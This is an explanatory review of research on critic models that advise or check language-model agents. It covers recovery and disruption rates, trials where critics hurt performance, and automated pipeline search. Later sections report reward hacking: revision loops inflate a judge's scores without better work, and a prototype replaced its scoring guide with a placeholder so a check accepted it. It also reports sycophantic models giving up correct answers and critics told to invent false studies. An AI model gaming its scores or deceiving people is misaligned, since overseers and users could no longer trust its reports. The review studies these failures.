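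The agents could look up the current state at any time but did so before only 7.3% of their actions. The critic could not look it up and had to rely on the same history as the agent. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues therefore propose that a sound program should block impossible actions, though they leave open whether the agents would then recover. Ten further tasks had no solution. The models recognised this in 8.9% of attempts across all methods, but the agents with a critic never did.

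These studies show that language-model critics do not always reject nearly every correct answer. Bohnet and colleagues' critic raised Gemini's score even on Mystery Blocksworld, from 22.3% to 35.2%, which would have been impossible if it had rejected almost every valid plan. In later tests, critics still approved faulty plans and failed to recognise impossible goals. But all these models except GPT-5 are well over a year older than the leading models of late 2026, so their error rates are poor estimates of current models' error rates.

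### A critic that knows more than the planner

In Blocksworld, the prompt contains everything needed to find a valid plan, and a model that criticises its own plan can only re-examine the same facts. PNLC's critic has learned from thousands of recorded attempts that the agent has not seen, so the early failures of self-criticism are weak evidence against it. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that ordinary training lacks certain information. Recorded failures provide some of it, so their argument slightly supports PNLC's critic. They also accept that a model could in principle learn to verify plans if no guarantee is required.

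In the kettle order, a program could enforce the shop's rule and block a second change, much as VAL would, but by then the agent has already made the mistake. To avoid it, the agent needs to know how often customers ask for another change, which it can learn from the records of past customers but not from the rules.

Other findings carry over more directly. Of the three jobs that Stechly and colleagues separated, PNLC's trained network takes over only the verdict. The language model still does the other two, and it can overlook the real danger just as GPT-4 overlooked the real conflict in a coloured network. False approvals can also build up wherever a critic's knowledge comes from. An agent that kept rewriting its appeal until the forecasts looked good would tend to stop at a plan the critic had overrated. PNLC limits this risk by rewriting only once.

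The donation agent cannot use the strongest simple method in these experiments, which is to keep guessing until a sound verifier accepts a plan. A trained critic could therefore be useful to it even if the critic makes far more mistakes than VAL, as long as the agent writes better appeals with the critic's advice than without it.

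## Trials with the critic switched on and off

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, ran the same agents on the same tasks with and without a critic that predicted failure very well. In most of their tests, the agents did worse with the critic.

### Recoveries and disruptions

Vasudev and colleagues count a *recovery* when an agent fails a task alone but completes it with the critic, and a *disruption* when it completes the task alone but fails with the critic. The critic does not change the result on any other task, so the change in the number of successes is the number of recoveries minus the number of disruptions.

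Let p be the agent's failure rate without the critic, r the share of those failures that become successes, and d the share of the original successes that become failures. Out of N tasks, the agent alone fails pN, of which rpN are recoveries. It completes (1 − p)N, of which d(1 − p)N are disruptions. Subtracting and dividing by N gives

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The change is positive when pr is greater than (1 − p)d. Adding pd to both sides turns this into p(r + d) > d, so the critic helps only if

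p > d / (r + d)

In the earlier example, 40 of 100 drafts are bad. The agent spoils 8 of the 60 good drafts, so d is about 13%. If it fixes 15 of the bad ones, r is 38% and the threshold is 26%, so the critic helps because the 40% failure rate is above the threshold. If it fixes only 6, r falls to 15%, the threshold rises to 47%, and the critic does harm.

The formula does not include the critic's accuracy, and detecting an error is a different skill from correcting it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%.

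The more often an agent succeeds without a critic, the larger r must be relative to d for the critic to help. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, uses the same identity to show that an agent with a 75% success rate breaks even when r is three times d, whereas one with a 95% success rate needs r to be 19 times d. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) had already applied this identity to repeated rounds of self-correction. If r and d stay the same from round to round, the chance of a correct answer approaches r/(r + d), whatever its starting value. Repeated review would then raise a weak agent's success rate and lower a strong one's towards the same level.

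Researchers often publish only the success rates before and after review, which leaves r and d uncertain. In Huang and colleagues' study, GPT-4's score on 200 school mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its answers. Reitich shows that this drop is consistent with any number of recoveries from 0 to 9, and so with 8 to 17 disruptions, since there must be 8 more disruptions than recoveries.

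### An accurate critic that did harm

Vasudev and colleagues trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters as a critic, using 7,636 recorded steps on HotpotQA and GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that can require web browsing and other tools. Each step's label showed whether the whole attempt succeeded. On new tasks the critic's AUROC, a ranking measure on which guessing scores 0.5, was 0.94. But the test steps came from only 21 tasks, and part of that score may come from recognising hard tasks rather than bad actions.

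The agents ran on three models, Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the program either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning that it might lead to failure. The warning gave no reason. Vasudev and colleagues tried both interventions with the critic's raw probabilities and with rescaled ones that were better calibrated, which made four versions. The agent could take up to 15 actions per task, and the critic could intervene up to three times.

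The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. ALFWorld, the game of household chores, was new to the critic.

| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen | 57.0 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| | GLM | 70.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| | MiniMax | 64.0 | 38.0 | 34.7 |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| | GLM | 34.4 | 31.1 | 23.3 |
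| | MiniMax | 46.7 | 16.7 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen | 5.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| | GLM | 14.7 | 15.8 | 13.4 |
| | MiniMax | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

MiniMax lost 26 points on HotpotQA and 30 on GAIA even with the best version of the critic. The critic improved results only on ALFWorld, where all three agents failed at least 84% of the time, and only Qwen gained more than about a point. A high failure rate did not guarantee a gain, since Qwen failed 81% of the GAIA tasks and every version of the critic made it worse.

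The success rates are firmer evidence than the recovery and disruption rates that Vasudev and colleagues publish for each agent, because their recovery and disruption counts don't fit the losses in the table. For HotpotQA and GAIA together, they report 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions for Qwen, which would mean a clear gain, and 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax, which would mean almost no change.

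### The pilot on household tasks

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before anyone puts a critic into use. In their own pilot, Qwen attempted 50 ALFWorld tasks and failed about 89% of the time. The critic recovered about 12% of the failures and disrupted about 56% of the successes:

threshold = 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 0.82

predicted change = 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.045

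The failure rate was above the threshold, and the predicted gain was about 4.5 points. The largest gain in the pilot was 4.7 points, but this agreement does not test the method, because the formula used rates from the same runs and had to reproduce their result apart from rounding.

Qwen failed 94% of the full set of 202 tasks. At that failure rate, the pilot's values of r and d imply a gain of about 8 points. Undoing actions gained only 1.1 points with rescaled probabilities and 2.1 with raw ones, and the best version, which added warnings, gained 2.8. The pilot's estimate was therefore right about the direction of the change but much too large. Vasudev and colleagues treat even the 2.8 points as directional evidence, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about four points. That gain also came from the best of four versions, which makes a lucky result more likely.

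The pilot is too small to estimate the disruption rate precisely, because the agent rarely succeeded. The published percentages are consistent with three runs of the 50 tasks in which the agent succeeded 16 times and failed 134 times, and the critic disrupted 9 of the successes and recovered 16 of the failures. With so few successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters. That would put the threshold between about 73% and 87%, and if the true recovery rate were 8% instead of 12%, the upper end would exceed 89%.

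Rates measured on one set of tasks may also predict results poorly on another. Reitich measured r and d on arithmetic problems of mixed difficulty, where one model received another's worked solution before answering. Predictions for new problems were off by less than one percentage point on average when the mix of difficulties was the same, and by seven when the new problems were all of one difficulty.

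### Interrupting a correct answer

According to Vasudev and colleagues, every disruption they examined began in the agent's first two steps, on tasks the agent would have completed immediately on its own. One HotpotQA question asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. Without the critic, Qwen immediately answered "Gweilo". With the critic on, the critic intervened three times and Qwen finally gave the term in Chinese characters, which counted as wrong.

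One intervention could also lead to another. Asked which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic intervened. This led the agent to start a search, which triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. The share of HotpotQA tasks that MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, which explains much of its collapse.

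The same push towards searching helped when the agent's first guess was wrong. When asked which show a presenter had hosted from 1962 to 1999, Qwen guessed *Saturday Night Live*. After the critic intervened, Qwen searched and found the right answer, *The Late Late Show*.

Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise against intervening in the first two steps, and estimate that this recovers two or three points where agents usually succeed. But when they allowed interventions on ALFWorld only after the fifth step, Qwen's success rate was 5.8% with warnings and 4.3% with undone actions, no better than the 5.8% it achieved alone. Presumably the mistakes worth correcting on household tasks were the early ones.

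### Other thresholds, larger critics and fuller feedback

On HotpotQA, Qwen's success rate was 57% without the critic and between 43% and 54% with it, as the threshold for intervening varied from 40% to 90%. Random interventions at the critic's usual rate gave 49%, compared with 51% when the critic chose the timing. Most of the drop on this benchmark evidently came from the interruptions themselves, and the critic's choice of when to interrupt made little difference.

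Vasudev and colleagues also trained critics with 14 billion parameters. With the small critic's training settings, a larger critic reached an AUROC of 0.905, compared with 0.936 for the small one. The best of four configurations reached 0.927. They attribute the lower scores to the limited variety of the training data. They did not run an agent with a larger critic, so this test measures only forecasting.

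In another test, the agent's own model wrote a fuller message whenever the critic predicted failure. Qwen scored 54.0% with this message, compared with 49.7% with the standard warning, but did worse than without a critic. MiniMax fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Vasudev and colleagues describe the messages as explanations that take the task and the flagged action into account, but their published template contains only the predicted chance of failure and a request to think more carefully and try another approach. It is therefore unclear whether either agent received a useful diagnosis.

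### Perfect warnings and perfect selection

To find the most that better forecasts could achieve, Vasudev and colleagues estimated the effect of undoing actions only in attempts that would otherwise fail. They compared this with perfect selection, in which the agent makes two complete attempts and a flawless judge picks the better one. The HotpotQA results, in percent, were:

| Agent | No critic | Perfect intervention | Perfect selection |
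|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.0 | 64.7 | 68.0 |
| GLM | 70.3 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| MiniMax | 64.0 | 68.0 | 75.0 |

The gap between the last two columns must come from the recovery rate. A perfect critic never touches a successful attempt, so d is zero and the gain is p × r. Vasudev and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the harm inherent in disrupting an agent mid-task. An agent that had gone wrong was more likely to succeed by starting again than by retrying a step. Undoing actions rescued about 18% of Qwen's failures, while a second attempt rescued 26%. For MiniMax, the figures were 11% and 31%.

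Perfect selection is also unachievable in practice. In a small trial, the critic had to choose between one successful and one failed attempt. It chose correctly in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen, but there were too few cases to show whether it can select better than chance. Selection also requires a task that the agent can attempt twice.

The selection results suggest that r and d may partly reflect chance. If the two attempts were ordinary runs without a critic, 11% of the questions changed from failure to success for Qwen by chance, and about as many should have changed the other way. Comparing two such runs would give a "recovery rate" of 26% and a "disruption rate" of 19%. In the one run for which Vasudev and colleagues describe individual cases, Qwen had 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions on 100 questions, no more than chance could produce. Chance should roughly cancel out in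 the overall change, and it cannot explain MiniMax's losses. But a pilot would need an additional run without the critic to show how many of the recoveries and disruptions the critic caused.

### Critics that give useful advice

PNLC's network is even smaller than this critic, but the PNLC agent reads the network's forecasts of named outcomes before it acts, so there is no action to undo. In Vasudev and colleagues' main trials, agents were told at most that failure was likely, partway through the task and with no indication of what to change. Their losses therefore don't imply that PNLC's forecasts do similar harm.

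The threshold still applies to PNLC, which raised shopping success from ReAct's 27% to 48%. It could have done so by rescuing 29% of the failures and spoiling none of the successes, or by rescuing 47% of the failures and spoiling half of the successes. Hong and colleagues tested it on tasks that the agent usually failed. With a newer model that usually succeeds, the same r and d could lower the success rate.

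*Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that advice during a task can work. Its critics, models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, learned from critiques by Claude Opus 4.6. Every five or ten steps, the critic read a coding agent's work so far, pointed out errors such as repeating a failed command, and suggested a change of strategy without writing any code. In one case, a missing software package prevented the agent from running its tests, and the critic advised it to read the source code instead.

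On 500 real software problems, the best trained critic for each of six agents raised success rates by 5.6 to 16.0 points. The agents failed 78% to 97% of the problems on their own, so they had few successes to lose. But Vasudev and colleagues found far smaller gains on ALFWorld with agents that failed at similar rates. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mainly on the agent and less on the critic, but Gandhi and colleagues' results count against this. With the same agent, GPT-OSS-120B, an untrained 4-billion-parameter critic lowered the success rate from 20.4% to 16.8%, while the same critic after training raised it to 34.8%.

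Some of the gains had little to do with strategy. The critic's messages included a reminder to submit a solution once the agent had used 100 of its 150 steps. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted solutions to only 36% of the problems without a critic, but to 70% with an untrained one. This increase accounted for about half of its eventual 16-point gain. Gandhi and colleagues also report each agent's results for the better of the two intervals between critiques, which slightly inflates the gains.

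The critic's advice was deliberately kept general, because a detailed critique can amount to doing the task for the agent. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the critic and could suggest specific code, Qwen3-32B solved 40.6% of the problems, compared with 26.8% when the advice was general. In 23 of 50 sampled problems, the agent copied more than 30% of its submitted lines directly from the critic.

### Reviewing a stronger writer

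*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the same finished drafts with and without review, which removes one source of luck. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competition problems and then reviewed both sets of drafts. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version. The last column of the table applies d/(r + d) to the published counts.

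| Writer | Reviewer | Success before | Success after | Failures fixed | Successes broken | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 10% |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 9% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 29% |

Review helped GPT-5.5 considerably, which failed 28% of the problems, but no reviewer improved on Claude alone. This is partly because few of Claude's drafts needed fixing. If GPT-5.5 had fixed and broken Claude's drafts at the same rates as its own, it would have lowered Claude's score by about one point. The remaining seven or eight points of the drop came from GPT-5.5 fixing a smaller share of Claude's failed drafts, and breaking a larger share of the working ones, than it did with its own. In one case,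 GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding medians with a new one that failed.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that reviewers first decide whether a draft needs any change. They caution that their examples only illustrate how reviews go right or wrong. One fix they describe merely removed formatting that had stopped the test program from reading a solution.

Deciding whether to intervene is difficult even for a reviewer that can run code. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent rejected all 157 of the faulty programs it reviewed but also 26 of the 143 correct ones. In 168 of the 300 reviews, it ran only its own corrected version of the program and never tested the original.

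### Criticism of the plan or of the answer

The timing of criticism also matters in longer projects. *HeurekaBench* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) tested a biology agent called Biomni on 50 open-ended research questions that required it to analyse data on gene activity in individual cells. GPT-4o scored its answers from 1 to 5 against published findings. A critic reviewed either the first plan or the finished analysis, and the agent could then revise the plan or do further work. The scores are averages over three runs.

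| Model running the agent | No critic | Critic after the first plan | Critic at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.08 | 1.92 | 2.40 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 1.85 | 1.56 | 1.73 |

Criticism of the plan lowered both models' scores. Criticism at the end raised GPT-OSS-120B's score considerably, to close to the 2.58 that Claude 4 Sonnet achieved without a critic, but slightly lowered Qwen's. Timing probably mattered because a critic at the end can see the results and point out a missing analysis, while a critic of the first plan has no more information about the data than the planner had.

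In one run that Panigrahi and colleagues examined in detail, criticism at the end raised GPT-OSS-120B's average for the 30 worst answers from 1.32 to 1.91, whereas criticism of the plan lowered its average for the four best from 4.55 to 2.00. Grouping answers by score exaggerates this apparent pattern of recovery and disruption. An answer that scored unusually well partly by luck will tend to score lower the next time, with or without a critic, and an unlucky one will tend to score higher. The averages over all 50 questions do not have this problem.

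Biomni's losses are only weak evidence against PNLC's timing, because PNLC's critic draws on records that the planner has not seen. It also reviews a new thought at every decision, when the results of earlier actions are available.

### Critics in everyday use

Companies have begun to sell coding agents with a built-in reviewer. The reviewer in GitHub's command-line assistant, called Rubber Duck, uses a Claude model to review the work of GPT models and a GPT model to review Claude's (GitHub, 2026). The main agent can submit its plans, designs, code and tests for review (GitHub, *About the rubber duck agent*). In GitHub's own evaluations, adding the reviewer to Claude Sonnet closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus. This figure is a net improvement on test tasks, so it doesn't show how many sound plans the reviewer spoiled or how much users benefit.

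Controlled trials of critics in daily use appear to be scarce. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Meta ran on a system that monitors its engineers' coding agents. At regular intervals, a language model checks whether the agent has ignored instructions, got stuck in a loop or repeatedly misused a tool, problems that occurred in about 29% of sessions. When the model finds one, the system adds advice to the agent's context without showing it to the engineer. For 15 days, Meta switched the system on for half of the traffic and off for the other half.

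The benefits were small. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, tokens per session fell by 5.3%, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. Nanda and colleagues also report that agents recovered in 91% of the sessions with a single intervention. A language model counted an agent as recovered if it judged that the particular problem had stopped and the agent was making progress, even if the agent didn't finish its task. The 91% figure has no comparison group, and they note that some agents corrected themselves before the advice arrived.

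The published results do not include how often the agents' code was correct or how often the advice disrupted a session that was going well, so they cannot be used to estimate r or d. Meta could estimate the overall effect of the advice on flagged sessions by withholding it from a random half of them and having engineers judge the finished code without knowing which agents had received advice. To count disruptions separately, Meta would have to run copies of the same session with and without the advice.

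## Which critic errors do harm

Counting recoveries and disruptions measures a critic's overall effect but doesn't show which of the critic's mistakes cause harm. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Critic Can Hurt*, studied this in automated machine learning, where a program searches for the best way to build a predictive model from a table of data. Each candidate, called a pipeline, combines a type of model, a way of preparing the data and a set of training options. A language model reads the scores of the pipelines tried so far, comments on them and guides the choice of the next one.

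### A critic that lost to random search

Each search could try 8 of 96 pipelines. Du and colleagues had scored all 96 in advance by AUC (also called AUROC), so the searches differed only in which pipelines they tried. Trying a pipeline revealed its score on one part of the data, and the program kept the highest-scoring pipeline so far. The final result was that pipeline's score on a separate test set.

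The experiment had four conditions. In the first, which had no critic, the program picked untried pipelines at random. The second repeated this random search with different random numbers. In the third, which used the real critic, the language model named each pipeline. In the fourth, an "oracle" always picked the best untried pipeline, which no real critic could do reliably.

A bad pipeline does little damage in this set-up because it scores badly and the program keeps the earlier best, but the program has no such check on critiques. A critique that wrongly favours one type of model can waste many rounds, and the search may end before it reaches pipelines that random selection would have found.

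With Llama 3.1 8B as the critic, the search did worse than random search on seven of eight datasets. A typical loss was about 0.03, and the largest was 0.245, on the Adult dataset, where random search reached 0.93 and the critic's search only 0.68. If the critic made no difference, so many losses of this size would occur less than 1% of the time. The possible gains were much smaller, since even the oracle beat random search by less than 0.01.

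A single call to the model produced both the assessment and the choice, so the experiment tests the two together. The two can disagree, as they did in one published run on Adult. The model kept giving good assessments to the type of pipeline that had scored 0.930 in the first round, while the scores of its later choices fell to 0.651. But that run can't explain the loss of 0.245, because the program kept the 0.930 pipeline, which was as good as the oracle's.

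Most of the stronger critics did less harm. The table shows the difference from random search on the six datasets in this comparison. Du and colleagues chose these datasets partly because the first critic had done badly on them.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Ministral 8B (2025) | Ministral 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −0.245 | +0.001 | +0.001 | −0.011 | +0.002 |
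| Electricity | −0.072 | −0.012 | +0.012 | −0.031 | +0.006 |
| JM1 | −0.080 | −0.003 | −0.002 | −0.011 | +0.002 |
| KC1 | −0.028 | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.023 | 0.000 |
| Bank marketing | −0.007 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.007 | +0.001 |
| Credit-g | +0.006 | −0.005 | −0.012 | +0.006 | −0.001 |

Size alone doesn't explain the pattern. The 70-billion-parameter Llama lost on the same five datasets as the smaller Llama, while a newer 8-billion-parameter model from another company came close to random search on most of them. Asking the original critic to reason step by step cut its loss on the Adult dataset to 0.041, from 0.278 in a separate set of runs.

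The harm also nearly disappeared when the search had 250 pipelines and 20 rounds, with the critic finishing 0.0003 ahead of random search on Adult. The numbers of pipelines and rounds both changed, so it is unclear which mattered. The same critic was harmless or slightly helpful when choosing forecasting methods and settings for document retrieval. Du and colleagues suspect that it happened to favor types of model other than those that worked on Adult, but they did not test this directly.

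### Random, worst-choice and misleading errors

To compare kinds of error, Du and colleagues started with a rule that chose pipelines well and replaced a growing share of its choices with bad ones. In a random error, the replacement was any untried pipeline. In a worst-choice error, it was the untried pipeline with the lowest score. In a misleading error, it was the worst pipeline that differed from the current best in only one component, so it looked like a sensible adjustment.

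Random errors lowered performance by at most 0.005 on any of the nine datasets, even when they replaced every choice. The loss was small because good guidance improved performance by only about 0.005 over the no-critic condition, in which every choice is random. Random errors would do more harm in a task where good guidance helped more.

Worst-choice and misleading errors did more harm, but the search tolerated many of them. On eight of the datasets, the loss passed 0.01 only when 60% to 90% of the choices were bad. With the good rule, the search got close to the best pipeline in one to three rounds, so a few sound choices out of eight were usually enough.

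Always making the worst available choice gave a loss of 0.084 on Adult, about a third of the real critic's loss. But no set of eight pipelines can have a lower best score than the eight worst, so the real critic's loss should not have been larger. The two experiments must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how the first pipeline was chosen, so their losses are not directly comparable.

This tolerance depends on being able to keep the best result so far. The donation agent cannot do that, because it can't take back a tactless appeal once the donor has read it.

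### When a critic can beat random search

Du and colleagues use a simplified model to work out how much bad guidance a critic can give and still be useful. In each round, one of three things happens:

- With probability q, the critic gives good guidance, and the search picks the best of m randomly drawn pipelines.
- With probability β, the critic gives harmful guidance, and the pick never improves on the best so far.
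- Otherwise, the search picks one pipeline at random.

Only the best result counts, so a round of good guidance is worth m random draws, a harmful round is worth none, and any other round is worth one. Over T rounds, the expected number of draws is

T × (qm + 1 − q − β) = T × (1 + q(m − 1) − β)

Random search gets T draws. The critic's search gets more on average only if

q(m − 1) > β

Suppose that T is 8, q is 0.25 and β is 0.5, so half of the rounds in the critic's search are wasted. If m is 4, q(m − 1) is 0.75, and the search is still equivalent to 8 × 1.25 = 10 draws. If m is 2, q(m − 1) falls to 0.25, and the search is equivalent to only 8 × 0.75 = 6 draws.

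The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because m draws in a single round can overlap. If the first is already excellent, the others add nothing. Let F be the probability that a random pipeline fails to beat the current best. A random round then improves the result with probability 1 − F, and a round with the critic does so with probability

q(1 − Fᵐ) + (1 − q − β)(1 − F)

The critic's round is more likely to bring an improvement when

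q(F + F² + … + Fᵐ⁻¹) > β

The bracket contains m − 1 terms, each less than 1 as long as improvement is possible, so the left side is smaller than q(m − 1). The critic therefore cannot help if q(m − 1) is β or less. But the left side can be β or less even when q(m − 1) is greater than β.

Du and colleagues give an example in which half of all pipelines are good, with q = 0.3, m = 3 and β = 0.3. The simple condition holds, since 0.6 is greater than 0.3. But while the search has found only bad pipelines, F is 0.5 and the left side is 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.225, which is less than β. Each round with the critic then finds a good pipeline with probability 0.4625, compared with 0.5 for a random pick. When good pipelines are rare, F is close to 1 and the simple condition is nearly exact. If only 5% were good, the same critic would find one with probability 0.063 per round, compared with 0.05 at random.

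Nobody has measured q, m or β for a real critic, so we can't yet use the condition to predict whether a particular critic will help. But it does show that a critic can be wrong more often than right and still be useful, if its good advice helps enough.

### Safeguards that return to random search

In the simplest safeguard Du and colleagues tested, the program ignores the critic and chooses the next pipeline at random if the critic's latest pick did not improve on the best score so far. They also trained a detector of harmful guidance, which takes as input the latest score, its difference from the best so far and the number of rounds used.

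Across six datasets, the unguarded critic averaged 0.0054 below random search. The simple rule averaged 0.0005 above random search, and the detector averaged 0.0002 below it. Neither safeguard guaranteed a result at least as good as random search on every dataset. The unguarded critic did far less harm here than in the main experiment, so the test doesn't show whether either safeguard would prevent a loss as large as 0.245.

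Tested on its own, the detector had recognised the real critic's wasted rounds with an AUC of 0.98. But its input included whether each round had raised the best score, and a round counted as wasted only if it had not.

Both safeguards performed about as well as random search, which needs no language model. They would be worth having mainly in tasks where good guidance can achieve much more than it could here.

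### Higher scores without better work

The pipeline search uses a real measurement to choose which result to keep. Using the critic's own score instead makes the critic's errors more dangerous, because repeated revision can lead the actor towards whatever the critic overrates. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

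Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, showed that revision can raise a critic's score more than it improves the work, even without any training. They had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays five times each, while a second copy of the model scored every draft from 1 to 10 and gave advice. Human graders used the same scoring guide but saw only one draft from any sequence of revisions. The model and the human graders gave similar scores to the original essays. As the revisions went on, the model's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

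Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge shared the same blind spots because they were the same model. But another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each draft on its own, gave scores close to the human ones, so sharing a model was not enough to inflate the scores. The shared conversation mattered more. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and larger when they saw three rounds instead of one. It was not statistically significant when one saw more rounds than the other. Perhaps a judge that has read its own advice gives credit for following it, even when the essay is no better. The experiment never paired two different models, so we can't tell how much using a different model as the judge would have helped.

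In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model with 4 billion parameters answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without an answer key, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. When the training rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's scores did not become inflated.

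A panel of three other models, each from a different model family, also approved wrong answers. It accepted an answer only if all three agreed, yet it approved 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. Using a different model as the critic may therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging worked much better, reducing the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. Telling it to recalculate while judging had no such effect. Zhou had kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without written reasoning, so the judge could solve most of the problems that the actor got wrong. When the actor could reason, it was right 76% to 88% of the time, and acceptance exceeded accuracy by only 9 to 13 points. The remedy also requires a correct answer to compare with, which an appeal to a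 donor doesn't have.

Similar failures have occurred in working systems. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly revised its own prompt. After a revision introduced the judge's preferred vocabulary, the judge approved 80.0% of the system's explanations, up from 23.1%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an earlier prototype that was supposed to improve a model that rated code from 1 to 5. The prototype replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder, and the model stopped giving ratings. The program recorded a 3 for everything, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program accepted the change. These cases come from small sets of tests and single runs, so they show how such failures happen but not how often.

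Some scoring errors can't be exploited. Wahi points out that a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks the answers correctly. Errors do harm when the judge overrates something the actor can learn to produce, such as a phrase the judge favours.

PNLC rewrites only once, so it has little room for this. NLAC is more exposed because one model writes both the actions and the critiques throughout training. But its critic also learns from recorded results, which should correct some of its overrating.

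### Giving up a correct answer

Du and colleagues corrupted the choices themselves, so their experiment doesn't show how an agent reacts to a wrong critique. Other researchers have tested this by challenging correct answers.

In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues challenged the answers of ten models on seven tasks. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. GPT-4 was more likely to change its wrong answers (about 30%) than its right ones (10%). But because 88% of its initial answers were right, it changed about nine right answers per 100 questions and only three or four wrong ones.

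Accuracy fell by 8 points after "Are you sure?" and by 23 after "I don't think so, are you sure?" Adding a claim to have a PhD in linguistics reduced the drop to 18 points, so the stated disagreement seems to have mattered more than the claimed authority.

In *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) wrote more elaborate false critiques and told the models to revise only when the criticism was justified. On a multiple-choice science test, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 76.0% when a critic rejected every answer without giving a reason, and to 54.6% when the critic invented studies and statistics. With the second critic, GPT-4o corrected more than half of its few original mistakes, which added about 2 points, but it also changed correct answers to wrong ones, which lost about 44. The reasoning model o4-mini lost only 2 points to the same kind of critic.

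A more capable critic can do more damage when it is wrong. Qwen2.5 32B's score fell from 95.3% to 68.0% when it wrote the false critiques itself, and to 60.4% when GPT-4.1 wrote them. In the pipeline search, stronger critics were generally safer. The results differ because Ming and colleagues instructed their critics to find fault, so extra ability made them more persuasive instead of more accurate.

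Newer models vary widely in how readily they change an answer when a user challenges it. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and compared each reply with one from the same conversation without the challenge. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often when the user stated the opposite view, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed mild doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict 13 points more often in response to the opposite view and 22 points more often in response to mild doubt. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts. These questions had no answer key, so a change was not necessarily a mistake. On arithmetic questions, which do have correct answers, one model reworked its calculation and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without writing out any work.

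The effect on moral questions was almost 40 points larger when a model's own answers were close to evenly split than when they always agreed. An agent is usually uncertain about what to say to a sceptical donor too, so it might be easy to sway on the decisions for which it most needs a critic.

Critics, too, can abandon correct verdicts when someone hints at a different answer. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested models that investigate whether an agent has completed its task. When someone who had "only skimmed" the work casually suggested that the agent might have failed, the models reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. In 75% of the cases where Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly changed its verdict to match a hint, it had already reached the correct conclusion in its own words.

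### Failing to use correct feedback

Agents also fail to make full use of good feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake without revealing the correct answer, which it had been given, often with a full solution. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, even the best models remained 15 to 25 points below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback.

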